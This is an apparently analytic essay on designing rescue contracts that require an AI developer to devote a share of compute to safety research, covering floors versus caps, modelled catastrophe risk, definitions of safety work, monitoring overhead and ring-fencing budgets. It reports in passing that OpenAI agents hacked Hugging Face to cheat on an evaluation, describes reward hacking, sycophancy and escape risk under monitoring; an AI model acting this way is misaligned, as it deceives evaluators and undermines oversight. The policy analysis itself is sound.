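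In the short run, a cap may be easier on a company that is out of cash, because it can sell the compute the cap frees. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A developer in that position would find buyers, but one that failed because its customers left would not. A cap does more harm in the longer term, because a rescue binds only one company. If that company alone must hold back its research, its models fall behind and its rivals take its customers. The rescuer could then lose its money and slow the industry very little. Dean and Larsen's cap makes more sense as a rule for every frontier developer, while a floor suits a contract with a single firm.

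A share of R&D compute lies between the two. If safety research must be at least 20 percent of R&D compute, capabilities research can be at most four times as large as safety research. The company can still expand capabilities research as long as safety research keeps pace. A drafter who likes a cap but worries about the company's survival could require this ratio in addition to a floor based on all compute. The floor would stop the company from meeting the ratio just by cutting capabilities research.

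A company subject to a floor gains by reporting ordinary research as safety research, while one subject to a cap gains by reporting capabilities work under any other heading, including customer service. Dean and Larsen classify any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Under that definition, work that does both counts towards a cap but not towards a floor.

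### Proposed sizes

The best-known figure is one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which it describes as comparable to their spending on capabilities. It argues that the risks are very large and the existing effort is small, with an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications on safety. It also argues that bigger models won't solve the safety problems by themselves, and that more research could make progress because so few people have worked on many of them.

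This is a good argument for spending much more, but it doesn't favour a third over a quarter or a half, and the paper contains no calculation of the fraction. Bengio and colleagues also count a wide range of work, including honesty, robustness and understanding how models reach their answers, as well as reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against misuse. Anyone who applied the same fraction to a narrower definition of safety research would be asking for more than they did.

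Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, suggest 25 percent of all compute in *How to pace the US frontier*, on condition that the company publishes nearly all of the work. They also suggest that at least 70 percent of compute must serve customers. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capabilities research, so safety research would make up at least 83 percent of the compute that isn't serving customers. The two floors are part of a plan to slow the whole industry by capping that remainder, so the 25 percent is not an estimate of how much safety research one company can usefully do. Lifland and colleagues call the proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

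The table compares these sizes by applying them to a firm that uses 68 percent of its compute for R&D, as in the first sample disclosure. It treats the one-third budget share as a share of compute. The proposals in the last two rows change how much compute goes to R&D.

| Figure | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | about 4% | 6% |
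| Dean and Larsen, first sample disclosure | 4% | 5.9% |
| Bengio and colleagues, one third of R&D | 23% | 33% |
| Larsen and Dean, second sample disclosure | 11% | 37% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 25% of all compute | 25% | at least 83% |

Requirements of one third and 25 percent are similar when measured against all compute but far apart when measured against R&D. Either would require roughly six times as much safety compute as the firm in the first sample disclosure provides.

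The required share can change over time. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the abilities of frontier models on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and to adjust the minimums accordingly. Bengio and colleagues argued for the same principle in 2024, proposing strict rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A rescue contract could require 10 percent at first and 25 percent once the company's best model passes a stated score. That way, the parties would agree on the higher figure while the rescuer still had its bargaining power.

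This kind of trigger gives the company a reason to score badly or to withhold its strongest model from testing. Lifland and colleagues would include private benchmarks and let outside evaluators test unreleased models. The contract would also need to specify a fixed version of the index, since a change in its method could change when the trigger is met. Raising the required share from 10 to 25 percent in a single day would disrupt the safety team and the rest of the company, so the increase should take effect over several quarters.

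### Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute

Unless a company has idle machines, extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in a model of one developer over an 18-month "takeoff", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan's "full speed" allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The developer's total compute doubles every six months.

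The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up with every month that an AI system of a given ability is in use, and part comes with each increase in ability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^−S. The total danger over the takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

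Gan takes the main risk figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent. Half of the normal learning about safety continues without dedicated compute, such as by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so nearly tripling that share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

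The regulator in the model limits how much service customers can lose. In the main case, they lose 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If safety research gets a constant share, this frees 14.8 percent of compute for it, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If safety research instead starts with more than a third of compute and drops to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability, the probability falls to 51 percent. Early research helps more because the knowledge gained reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less early on, because there is less compute to serve them with and the models are worse.

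Gan also runs the model with a full-speed probability of 25 percent, which the same approach lowers to 14 percent. Both results reflect the same change, a fall in H of almost half. The model doesn't help determine whether the starting risk is 75 percent, 25 percent or something much lower.

In these results, all the extra compute comes from customers. Taking it from capabilities research instead removes about 25 percent more danger per unit, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of ability. But it also delays better models and the day when capabilities research is complete and its machines can serve customers. If customers could then use all the freed machines, their share of compute would jump to 95 percent, so the delay would hurt them a lot and it is better to take the extra compute from them now. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent,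 the delay would do little harm and capabilities research should contribute too. The break-even point is when customers could use 63.5 percent.

That answer depends on how much of its compute the developer already uses for capabilities research. Above about 64 percent, losing a percentage point delays research so little that taking compute from research harms the developer less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. The firm in Dean and Larsen's first sample disclosure is at 64 or 66 percent, depending on the "trained on" entry. Gan puts Anthropic above 64 percent because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

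For a rescued company, there is a further reason to take the compute from capabilities research, which brings in no revenue in the short run. Gan measures the service that customers lose but not the revenue that the company loses. A developer that has run out of money needs its paying customers, and if a safety share takes machines away from them, the rescuer may have to make up the lost income.

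A calibrated model like this one works out what follows from stated judgements, and it is most useful for identifying which of those judgements matter. The productivity of safety research matters a great deal. Gan reruns the model with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, leaving the underlying dangers unchanged. At the standard productivity, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. At half the productivity, the probability falls from 93.5 to 88.4 percent, and at a quarter, from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. Nobody has measured this productivity in the real world. The model also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce every allocation and that the developer has no aims of its own, which leaves out the main difficulties a real regulator would face.

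The advice on timing is less sensitive to these numbers and easier to use. A simple schedule that gives safety 25.8 percent until models are 30 percent of the way through the takeoff, and 5 percent afterwards, lowers the probability to 52.1 percent, almost as low as under the best schedule Gan found. This conflicts with a trigger that keeps raising the share as models improve. Gan's result could reverse if safety research became at least three times as productive during the takeoff. Some safety researchers might expect such a rise, because they can't study the failures of advanced models before those models exist. Gan's takeoff begins only when AI can automate coding, so a trigger could still decide when the high share starts.

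Gan's model does not include hiring, but a safety team that has been using 4 percent of a company's compute could not make good use of 25 percent immediately. A rescuer could require the share to rise over two or three quarters, stay at its peak for a fixed term, and fall only after an outside review. The company would then have to provide most of the safety compute early, while the rescuer is still paying in instalments and can withhold the next one.

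## Deciding which work counts as safety research

A company that must raise its safety share from 4 to 25 percent within a few quarters can start new safety projects or search its existing research for work that might count. Searching costs much less and need not involve lying, because much of a frontier developer's work makes models both safer and more capable. The contract therefore needs a test that the company, and later its auditor, can use to decide which work qualifies.

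### Work that serves both ends

Training on human feedback makes a model both less harmful and more useful. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage, alongside honesty and harmlessness. If a developer combines these in one training run, the logs will show a single job with a single GPU-hour total, and somebody has to decide how much of it was for safety.

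Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity) to catch this in real time. Catching it clearly matters for safety. In July, Goodfire recounts, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the code-hosting firm Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. But a developer could also use such probes to discard training attempts in which its model cheated, and a coding model trained only on honest attempts would probably be a better product.

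Evaluations have the same double use. A safety team can test whether a model can do AI research by itself to see if it is becoming dangerous. The capabilities team can then try to raise the model's score on the same test, and can train the model on the tasks if a computer can grade them.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Arguments about whether a topic is "really" safety research seldom involve any measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, set out to measure how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They say no earlier study had checked this systematically. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

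The researchers first needed one number for each model's general ability. They collected scores on 12 standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and common sense for 26 chat models. They did the same for 27 base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. For model i:

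capabilities score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The score is the sum of the model's rescaled test results, each multiplied by that test's weight. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

Next, they took each safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capabilities score. For this they used Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

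ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 percent, opposite rankings give −100 percent, and unrelated ones give about zero. If two rankings of four models differ only in that two neighbours have changed places, the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. The researchers also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could establish or estimate for 21 of the chat models.

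As a yardstick, Ren and colleagues note that the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. They treat anything below 40 percent as low. These are their main results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
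| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from prejudice | −37.3% | −17.5% |
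| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

MT-Bench is a benchmark for alignment with human preferences, but its scores correlate more strongly with general ability than the capability tests correlate with one another on average. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher MT-Bench score and report it as progress on alignment. The same goes for TruthfulQA and ETHICS.

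The study counts MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy among its low correlations, which is a little misleading because the correlation for sycophancy is strongly negative, at −66.8 percent. The more capable models were markedly more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Anyone funding safety research has special reason to support work on problems like this one, since ordinary progress seems to make them worse.

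Results also differed widely within a single topic. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions and a second set in which the text supplies the answer. Scores on the ambiguous set have a correlation of −37.3 percent with capabilities, while scores on the second set have a correlation of 76.8 percent because it mostly tests reading. BBQ's designers included the second set only as a comparison, yet Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers have cited it as a safety result. Measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show a similar split. On the same questions, one common measure (root mean square calibration error) had a correlation of 20.1 percent with accuracy, and another (the Brier score) had a correlation of 95.5 percent. The Brier score combines calibration error with a further term, and in comparisons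 between models it mostly reflects how many answers each gets right.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with its ability, while scores on tests of how it is inclined to behave may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. They also reviewed the usual verbal arguments for and against each research area and found them a poor guide to the results.

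The numbers call for some caution because they come from 26 models, several of which belong to the same families and so aren't independent. With a sample that size, a correlation normally has to exceed about 39 percent to rule out chance, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs may not differ from zero. The study's verdict on "scalable oversight", research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, also seems too harsh. It is based on GPQA and QuALITY, but researchers in that field often use such datasets as a source of hard questions, to test whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help. A model's own score on the questions doesn't measure that.

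### Why a benchmark cannot classify a project

The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on 2026 models, so the percentages may have shifted. Later work gives a reason not to count every link with capabilities against a project. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger separate classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The assessments improve as the models do, so a benchmark of them would probably correlate with capabilities, yet the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

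A correlation across models also describes differences between finished models, not the effect of a project on one model. Suppose a team raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 60 to 70 without changing its other scores. The project improved only truthfulness, even though TruthfulQA has an 81 percent correlation with capabilities across models. Another team might raise a score on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark with a low correlation, by training a generally better model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this difference for the Brier score, which is misleading for comparing models but may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

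Much safety research, including much early-stage interpretability work, has no benchmark. A low correlation with general ability shows only that a benchmark measures something else, which may be useless. An auditor could reasonably use the study to reject a claim such as "our MT-Bench score rose, so this was safety work". But to decide what a team's 10,000 GPU-hours were for, the auditor needs a test that applies to the project rather than to a benchmark.

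### Four tests and three projects

The drafter could rely on the stated purpose of the work, its expected effect on capabilities, a closed list of topics, or the ruling of a panel. Three imaginary projects show how these tests differ:

- The feedback project collects people's ratings of a chatbot's answers for honesty and usefulness and trains the next version on them.
- The cheating detector is a set of probes like Goodfire's.
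- The research test is a set of tasks that show whether a model could automate AI research.

| Test | Feedback project | Cheating detector | Research test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Counts if the company calls it alignment | Counts | Counts |
| Effect on capabilities | Doesn't count | Counts unless it improves training | Counts unless the company trains on the tasks |
| Closed list | Depends on the wording | Counts | Counts |
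| Panel | Probably doesn't count, or counts in part | Probably counts | Probably counts, with conditions |

Anthropic already applies a rule based on purpose. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for the first 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Staff can easily follow a rule about what research is "aimed" at, because they generally know why they are running an experiment. The rule is weaker in a contract that rewards the company for having the right aim. The head of the feedback project could sincerely describe it as alignment research in the safety report and as product improvement in the budget request. An auditor can at least compare those documents, and a purpose the team recorded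 before the project started is better evidence than one the company supplies at the end of the quarter.

A test based on effects ignores motives. Larsen and Dean's definition excludes any project that increases capabilities. Their central examples of capabilities work are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The feedback project clearly fails this test. The cheating detector passes if the company uses it only for monitoring, but fails once the company uses it to improve training. Applied strictly, the test could leave almost nothing in the safety category, since anything researchers learn about how models work might help somebody build a better one. It would be better for a contract to allow "minimal" side benefits, as their sample disclosure does.

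A safety method's effect on capabilities is also hard to predict. The company could train two copies of a small model, one with the new method and one without, and compare them on ordinary capability tests. This comparison would reveal whether the method makes models more capable in general, but it would use compute and miss slower effects, such as an idea that leads to a faster training method a year later.

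A closed list is the most predictable of the four tests. It might include interpretability, detecting deception, controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and testing for dangerous abilities. The company would know which work counts before spending anything, and an auditor with modest technical knowledge could apply most of the list. But a topic's name can come to cover other work. Many people would list "scalable oversight", yet Ren and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly used the term for feedback methods that improve a model's mathematics. The BBQ and calibration results suggest that even an accurate topic label can cover both kinds of work. A list also becomes outdated, so the contract needs a way to amend it that the company doesn't control.

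A panel of outside researchers can judge the work itself rather than its label. It could let the company count the cheating detector's development but not the training runs that use it, or approve the research test on condition that nobody trains on its tasks. To judge well, the panel needs to see project plans and code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and monitor measures such as how the company allocates its compute. A panel with that access could make informed rulings, but Anthropic's plan does not give outsiders the power to decide what counts as safety research.

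Panels are open to pressure and bias, as expert judgement usually is. Lifland and colleagues, writing about outside assessors of AI risk, expect companies to press their case hard and note that nobody can prove a judgement call was biased. The same problems apply to panels deciding what counts as safety research. Many qualified panellists will also be former employees of the company or hope to work there.

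A rescue contract can combine these tests. Only work on a closed list may qualify, and an effects clause excludes any listed work that the company expects to produce more than a minimal gain in capabilities. The panel rules on the largest projects and on disputed ones, where possible before the company starts them. Its rulings bind later cases of the same kind. The company still records the stated purpose of the work so that the auditor can compare it with other records. A job counts only if the company can show that it qualifies.

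### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define capabilities work instead of safety research. They want to slow AI progress by restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, while leaving other uses unrestricted. Their definition has to meet three requirements. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow progress. It must still do so when companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label. And reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

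They point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity is a very simple definition that meets all three requirements. They make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because access for outsiders spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

Three kinds of activity fall outside the capabilities total on this approach, and a safety share would have to treat each of them differently from a cap:

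- External access, such as customers' use of finished models, isn't capabilities work, but it isn't safety research either. Under a safety share based on all compute, it belongs in the base and never in qualifying use.
- "Narrow product development" belongs in the base too. Fitting a finished model into a phone app would presumably be an example. Without this category, a company might argue that any research which doesn't advance the frontier must be safety research.
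- "Narrow safety activities" are the only ones that could count towards the share. The word "narrow" matters here, because a wide category would let in the feedback project.

Westover and Sheffield say that if the definition proves hard to apply, regulators could drop either or both of the "narrow" exceptions, for product and safety work, and count that work as capabilities research. That is a sensible fallback for a cap on capabilities research. A required safety share could also drop the product exception, but it has to keep the safety exception, because otherwise no work would count toward the share. Regulators would therefore have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which they could avoid under a cap.

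The definition's designers would much rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they deliberately made it err in that direction. For a safety share, this means they would rather wrongly exclude a project than wrongly include one.

That preference also makes sense for a rescuer, for a somewhat different reason. Suppose a company owes 10 units of safety research and has 6 units of work that clearly qualifies and 6 of mixed work like the feedback project. If the mixed work counts, the company already has 12 units and doesn't have to do anything new. If it doesn't, the company must do 4 more units of clear safety research. Excluding the mixed work seldom ends it, because customers pay for models that follow instructions and behave well, so the company would fund it anyway.

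A strict rule would also exclude some research that helps safety a great deal, helps capabilities only a little, and has no paying customer. A company under pressure to fill a quota would neglect this research in favour of work that is easy to certify, perhaps on small old models where nobody could suspect a commercial benefit. The panel should be able to admit the neglected projects one at a time, with published reasons. A formula that instead counted all mixed work at, say, 50 percent would let the company fill half its quota with product training by running twice as much as it would need at full credit.

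Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This avoids many disputes under a compute rule, since a panel can concentrate on the few projects that use most of the compute. It doesn't work for a spending rule, because a group of theorists with no chips may cost several million dollars a year in salaries. A contract that also has a spending requirement therefore needs a definition that covers people's work as well as computing jobs.

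They stress that they aren't offering a perfect measure of whether an activity will improve capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. Larsen and Dean likewise say the exact definition isn't that important, as long as companies can't greatly advance capabilities with compute outside the capabilities category. That is nearly enough for a cap but not for a required safety share, because compute that does nothing for capabilities may do nothing for safety either.

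### Monitoring and the 20 percent overhead

Compute used for safeguards is the largest item that a company could plausibly count as safety research under a loose definition. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new monitoring system. Constantin reported that it covers only the riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the compute that work uses, so the overhead is less than a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the overhead.

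If c is the fraction of a company's other compute that such a system covers, monitoring takes up this share of all compute:

0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

| Work covered | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

If monitoring counted as safety research, a company with a required safety share of 10 percent could comply without any research projects once its monitors covered 56 percent of its work. With full coverage, it could exceed a 15 percent share. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its work the system covers, so outsiders can't place the company in the table.

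There is a case for counting monitoring toward the quota. It probably prevents more harm this year than most research does, and a company that runs it gives up compute it could have sold. If only research counts, a struggling company might cut back its monitoring to free machines for the quota. OpenAI's system also monitors research, where an escape could do the most damage, so it is more closely connected to safety research than a spam filter is.

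Even so, a rescuer should leave monitoring out. It is an operating cost that lets the company see what one model did today but doesn't produce methods for controlling the next one. Counting it would also reward waste, because a less efficient monitor would add more to the company's safety share. Claude's self-assessment uses little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short added instruction and a few words of output. A company that replaced an expensive classifier with a check like this would see its reported safety share fall, although its safeguards might be just as good.

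Zhang and colleagues had to design the self-assessment, choose what it should report and compare its verdicts with those of a stronger classifier, all of which is clearly safety research. A workable rule would count the compute used to invent and test a safeguard, but not the compute used to run it once it begins protecting real work. Trials on live traffic need a time limit, perhaps 60 days, or a company could keep its whole monitoring system on trial indefinitely. The extra compute used in later experiments to improve the safeguard would also count.

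The contract should address the worry about weaker monitoring with a separate condition. It could require the company to monitor certain kinds of work and catch a stated proportion of planted test cases. Monitoring can be judged by its results because the tester knows which cases should be caught. Compute used for safeguards should still count toward the total from which the required share of safety research is calculated. As long as the company's stock of chips is fixed, more monitoring doesn't change that total, so the company doesn't owe more safety research.

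### Publication instead of judgement

Every rule so far requires somebody to decide what a piece of research is or does. The AI Futures Project's plan for a 25 percent minimum, by Lifland and colleagues, tries to avoid this. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of the work done with the required compute, but they wouldn't have to decide whether it was safety research.

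Requiring publication is meant to remove the reason for cheating. A company that used compute set aside for safety to do capabilities research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Its rivals could read about a faster training method, for example, as soon as the auditor confirmed publication. Publication would also make flagrant violations easy for outsiders to spot.

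Publication gives a company a real but partial incentive not to count capabilities research as safety research. Under a required minimum, the company must use the compute either way, so studying faster training costs it no more than studying deception by AI models. A faster training method still lowers the company's own bills after it is published, and some improvements, such as better software for its particular mix of chips, may be of little use to rivals. But publication removes the lead over competitors, which for most frontier developers is the main point of capabilities research.

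Requiring publication also discourages relabelling, since a company that moves an existing project into the safety category must give up that project's secrecy. The loss is large for a new training method and close to zero for work the company was going to publish anyway. A developer that already releases many papers and free software tools could fill part of its quota with them without losing anything.

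Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities. Results would be public by default, and so would code, except for categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and be instructed to ensure that any capabilities progress was made public. Regulators would adjust these rules until the compute produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 percent.

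This brings back some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to remove, because an auditor who must make sure that capabilities progress is public has to be able to recognise such progress. But the auditor needs to make that judgement only when the company wants to keep something secret, which should happen far less often than once per project.

Lifland and colleagues take the objection about trade secrets most seriously. If everything must be public, a company won't want to use its best models and current training code in safety experiments, because they would leak. The safety team would then work with older or simplified systems, and its results might not apply to the models that matter. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly faced a similar problem with hardware, getting the oldest machines. The exceptions are meant to strike a balance, but the proposal's designers say they are unsure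 where it lies.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A study of how models help with biological weapons may include the dangerous information the models provide, and a list of attacks that a misuse filter misses mainly helps attackers until the company fixes the filter. Even Anthropic's public account of self-assessment gives only an illustrative version of the instruction that Claude receives. The exceptions would have to cover such material, with a time limit where a fix is possible. Otherwise the rule would discourage some of the most urgent research, since the company could neither publish the results nor count the work.

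Published safety research can still speed up capabilities, and it does so for the whole industry at once. In their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25 percent of compute in published safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5 percent directly on capabilities would. Their plan leaves only 5 percent of compute for capabilities, so this spillover would double the effective amount. At a company that used half its compute for capabilities research, the same spillover would add a tenth.

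A more basic problem for a rescuer is that, if auditors check only for publication, a company could use its safety compute for weather forecasting, publish everything and comply. That would matter less in a plan to slow AI progress, because the compute would not be making models more capable, but a rescuer that asked for safety research would have gained nothing. Lifland and colleagues describe a competing version in which auditors verify that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capabilities insights into its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum according to the size of that gain. Lifland and colleagues consider this version competitive with their preferred one. It solves the weather-forecasting problem, but it needs the expert judgement that the publication check was meant to replace.

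A rescue contract can count work only if it is on the closed list and the company publishes it within, say, six months. The list excludes work such as weather forecasts, and the publication requirement discourages the company from passing off a valuable training method as interpretability, because it would have to reveal the method. For research too dangerous or too revealing to release, the company would give the full results to the panel and publish a short description of the project, the compute it used and the reason for withholding the rest.

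## Setting money and machines apart

Most of the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team would have met any reasonable definition of safety research, but executives still refused its requests for chips. A rescue contract therefore has to keep the required money and machines away from people who would rather use them for something else. A rule or structure that does this is called a ring-fence. It makes resources available for safety research but doesn't guarantee that the total devoted to safety increases, because a company can fund its existing safety projects from the ring-fenced resources and use what this frees up for other work.

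### Ring-fencing money

Suppose a company must spend $500 million a year on safety research, or $125 million a quarter. It could ring-fence the money in four steps:

1. At the start of the quarter, the company moves $125 million into a separate bank account. Many large companies sweep the balances of all their accounts into a central pool every night, so the agreement with the bank has to exempt this one.
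2. The agreement limits what the money can buy, for example to safety researchers' pay, outside grants, equipment, and compute for qualifying projects. A bank can't judge whether an experiment is safety research, so each payment also needs the signature of somebody who can.
3. That person releases the money against approved plans. A plan names the project, its staff, the compute it needs and its expected cost. The money comes in monthly portions, so a project that stalls doesn't use up its whole budget.
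4. The accountants keep a separate ledger in which every payment carries a project number. An auditor can then follow a dollar from the account to a salary or a bill for GPU-hours.

Much of this money would flow back to the company, because its safety team would use the company's own data centres, so the internal price of compute matters a great deal. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which makes 20 million GPU-hours worth $59 million. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time as $5.97 an hour, or $119 million for the same amount. A company that charged its safety team the higher price would use up another $60 million of the requirement for the same compute. The contract should cap the internal charge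 at the company's own cost or a named market rate, whichever is lower.

The main drawback of a separate account is that it ties up cash, which a rescued company has little of. Monthly deposits would reduce the amount tied up at any time from $125 million to about $42 million.

### Ring-fencing compute

A company can dedicate particular machines to safety research and bar everyone else from them. Alternatively, it can guarantee the safety team a quota in the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips. Under a quota, other teams can borrow chips that the safety team isn't using, but the scheduler takes them back when a safety job needs them. The interrupted job resumes later from its last saved state.

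Dedicated machines are easier to check, since an auditor can visit and count them. But research comes in bursts. If the safety team has 1,000 dedicated chips and uses 600 on average, an average of 400 sit idle. A quota avoids most of that waste, but an administrator can shrink it by editing a settings file. The contract should therefore require the safety team's consent to any cut and a change log that administrators can't alter.

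With either method, the reserve must be larger than the required amount of use. Larsen and Dean report idle compute separately from research, and safety compute should likewise include only the hours when safety jobs run. If a team must use the equivalent of 1,000 chips and keeps its machines busy 90 percent of the time, it needs about 1,111 chips. With only 1,000, it would miss its target every quarter and could never catch up after a slow week. A quota can help by letting the team exceed its normal allocation for short periods.

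The contract also needs a minimum standard for the chips, because a company that owes a number of H100-equivalent hours can save money by supplying old chips and keeping the new ones. EconoTimes put the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour. A B200 has roughly 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the computing an H100 does in an hour costs about $4.14 on a B200 and $2.95 on an H100. Requiring at least half the hours to be on the type of chip that trained the company's latest frontier model would limit this substitution.

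First call on capacity means that the scheduler fills the safety quota before it serves any other use. This matters most when capacity suddenly shrinks. If a company with 10,000 chips and a safety quota of 1,000 loses 2,000 chips in a power failure, its managers will be tempted to take machines from the safety team, which has no customers. With first call, the safety team keeps its 1,000 chips and everyone else shares the loss. Safeguard compute should be the exception and come before safety research, because otherwise the company might run its models without monitors. If executives override the rule in an emergency, the company should add the lost hours to what it owes.

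### Who controls the budget

Leaving control with the company's management is the cheapest arrangement, because managers know which machines are available and which experiments are feasible, and the company doesn't have to set up a new institution. The separate account and the scheduler log prevent managers from casually diverting money or machines, since they would have to break a written rule and leave a record. But management can still hold back the research by taking months to approve plans, leaving vacancies unfilled, and favouring whichever qualifying projects do the most for the next product.

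An internal safety head with a protected budget can approve projects without asking the people who run the products. The authority then belongs to the office rather than to a person such as Ilya Sutskever, whose standing had helped OpenAI's team get chips. The head would need a fixed term, direct access to the board, and a rule against dismissal without the rescuer's consent. A head who owns shares in the company and hopes to keep working there may still avoid embarrassing it. The research could also suffer, because nobody in the company could easily stop a head who spent years on a favourite idea that wasn't working.

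The third possibility is an outside trustee or fund. A trustee could hold the money and pay for approved work inside the company, while a fund could give grants to researchers elsewhere. Either would prevent management from spending the money on anything else, and the money could outlast the company. But outside control is slower, and trustees need technical advisers who can read confidential plans. University researchers usually can't work with a developer's unreleased models or training code, so a fund that paid only for outside work couldn't support many of the most relevant experiments. A trustee can refuse to pay a bill, but it can't make the company's engineers fix a broken cluster, and it can't easily control chips inside the company's secure network.

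A rescuer could divide the job between an internal head, who would choose the projects and direct the machines, and a trustee, who would hold the cash and release it when the head's plans met the contract's definition of safety research. Management would then control neither the machines nor the cash. The trustee would need a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which a plan would go ahead unless the trustee had objected in writing. Otherwise, the head and the trustee could delay the research if both were cautious.

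### When required spending replaces existing spending

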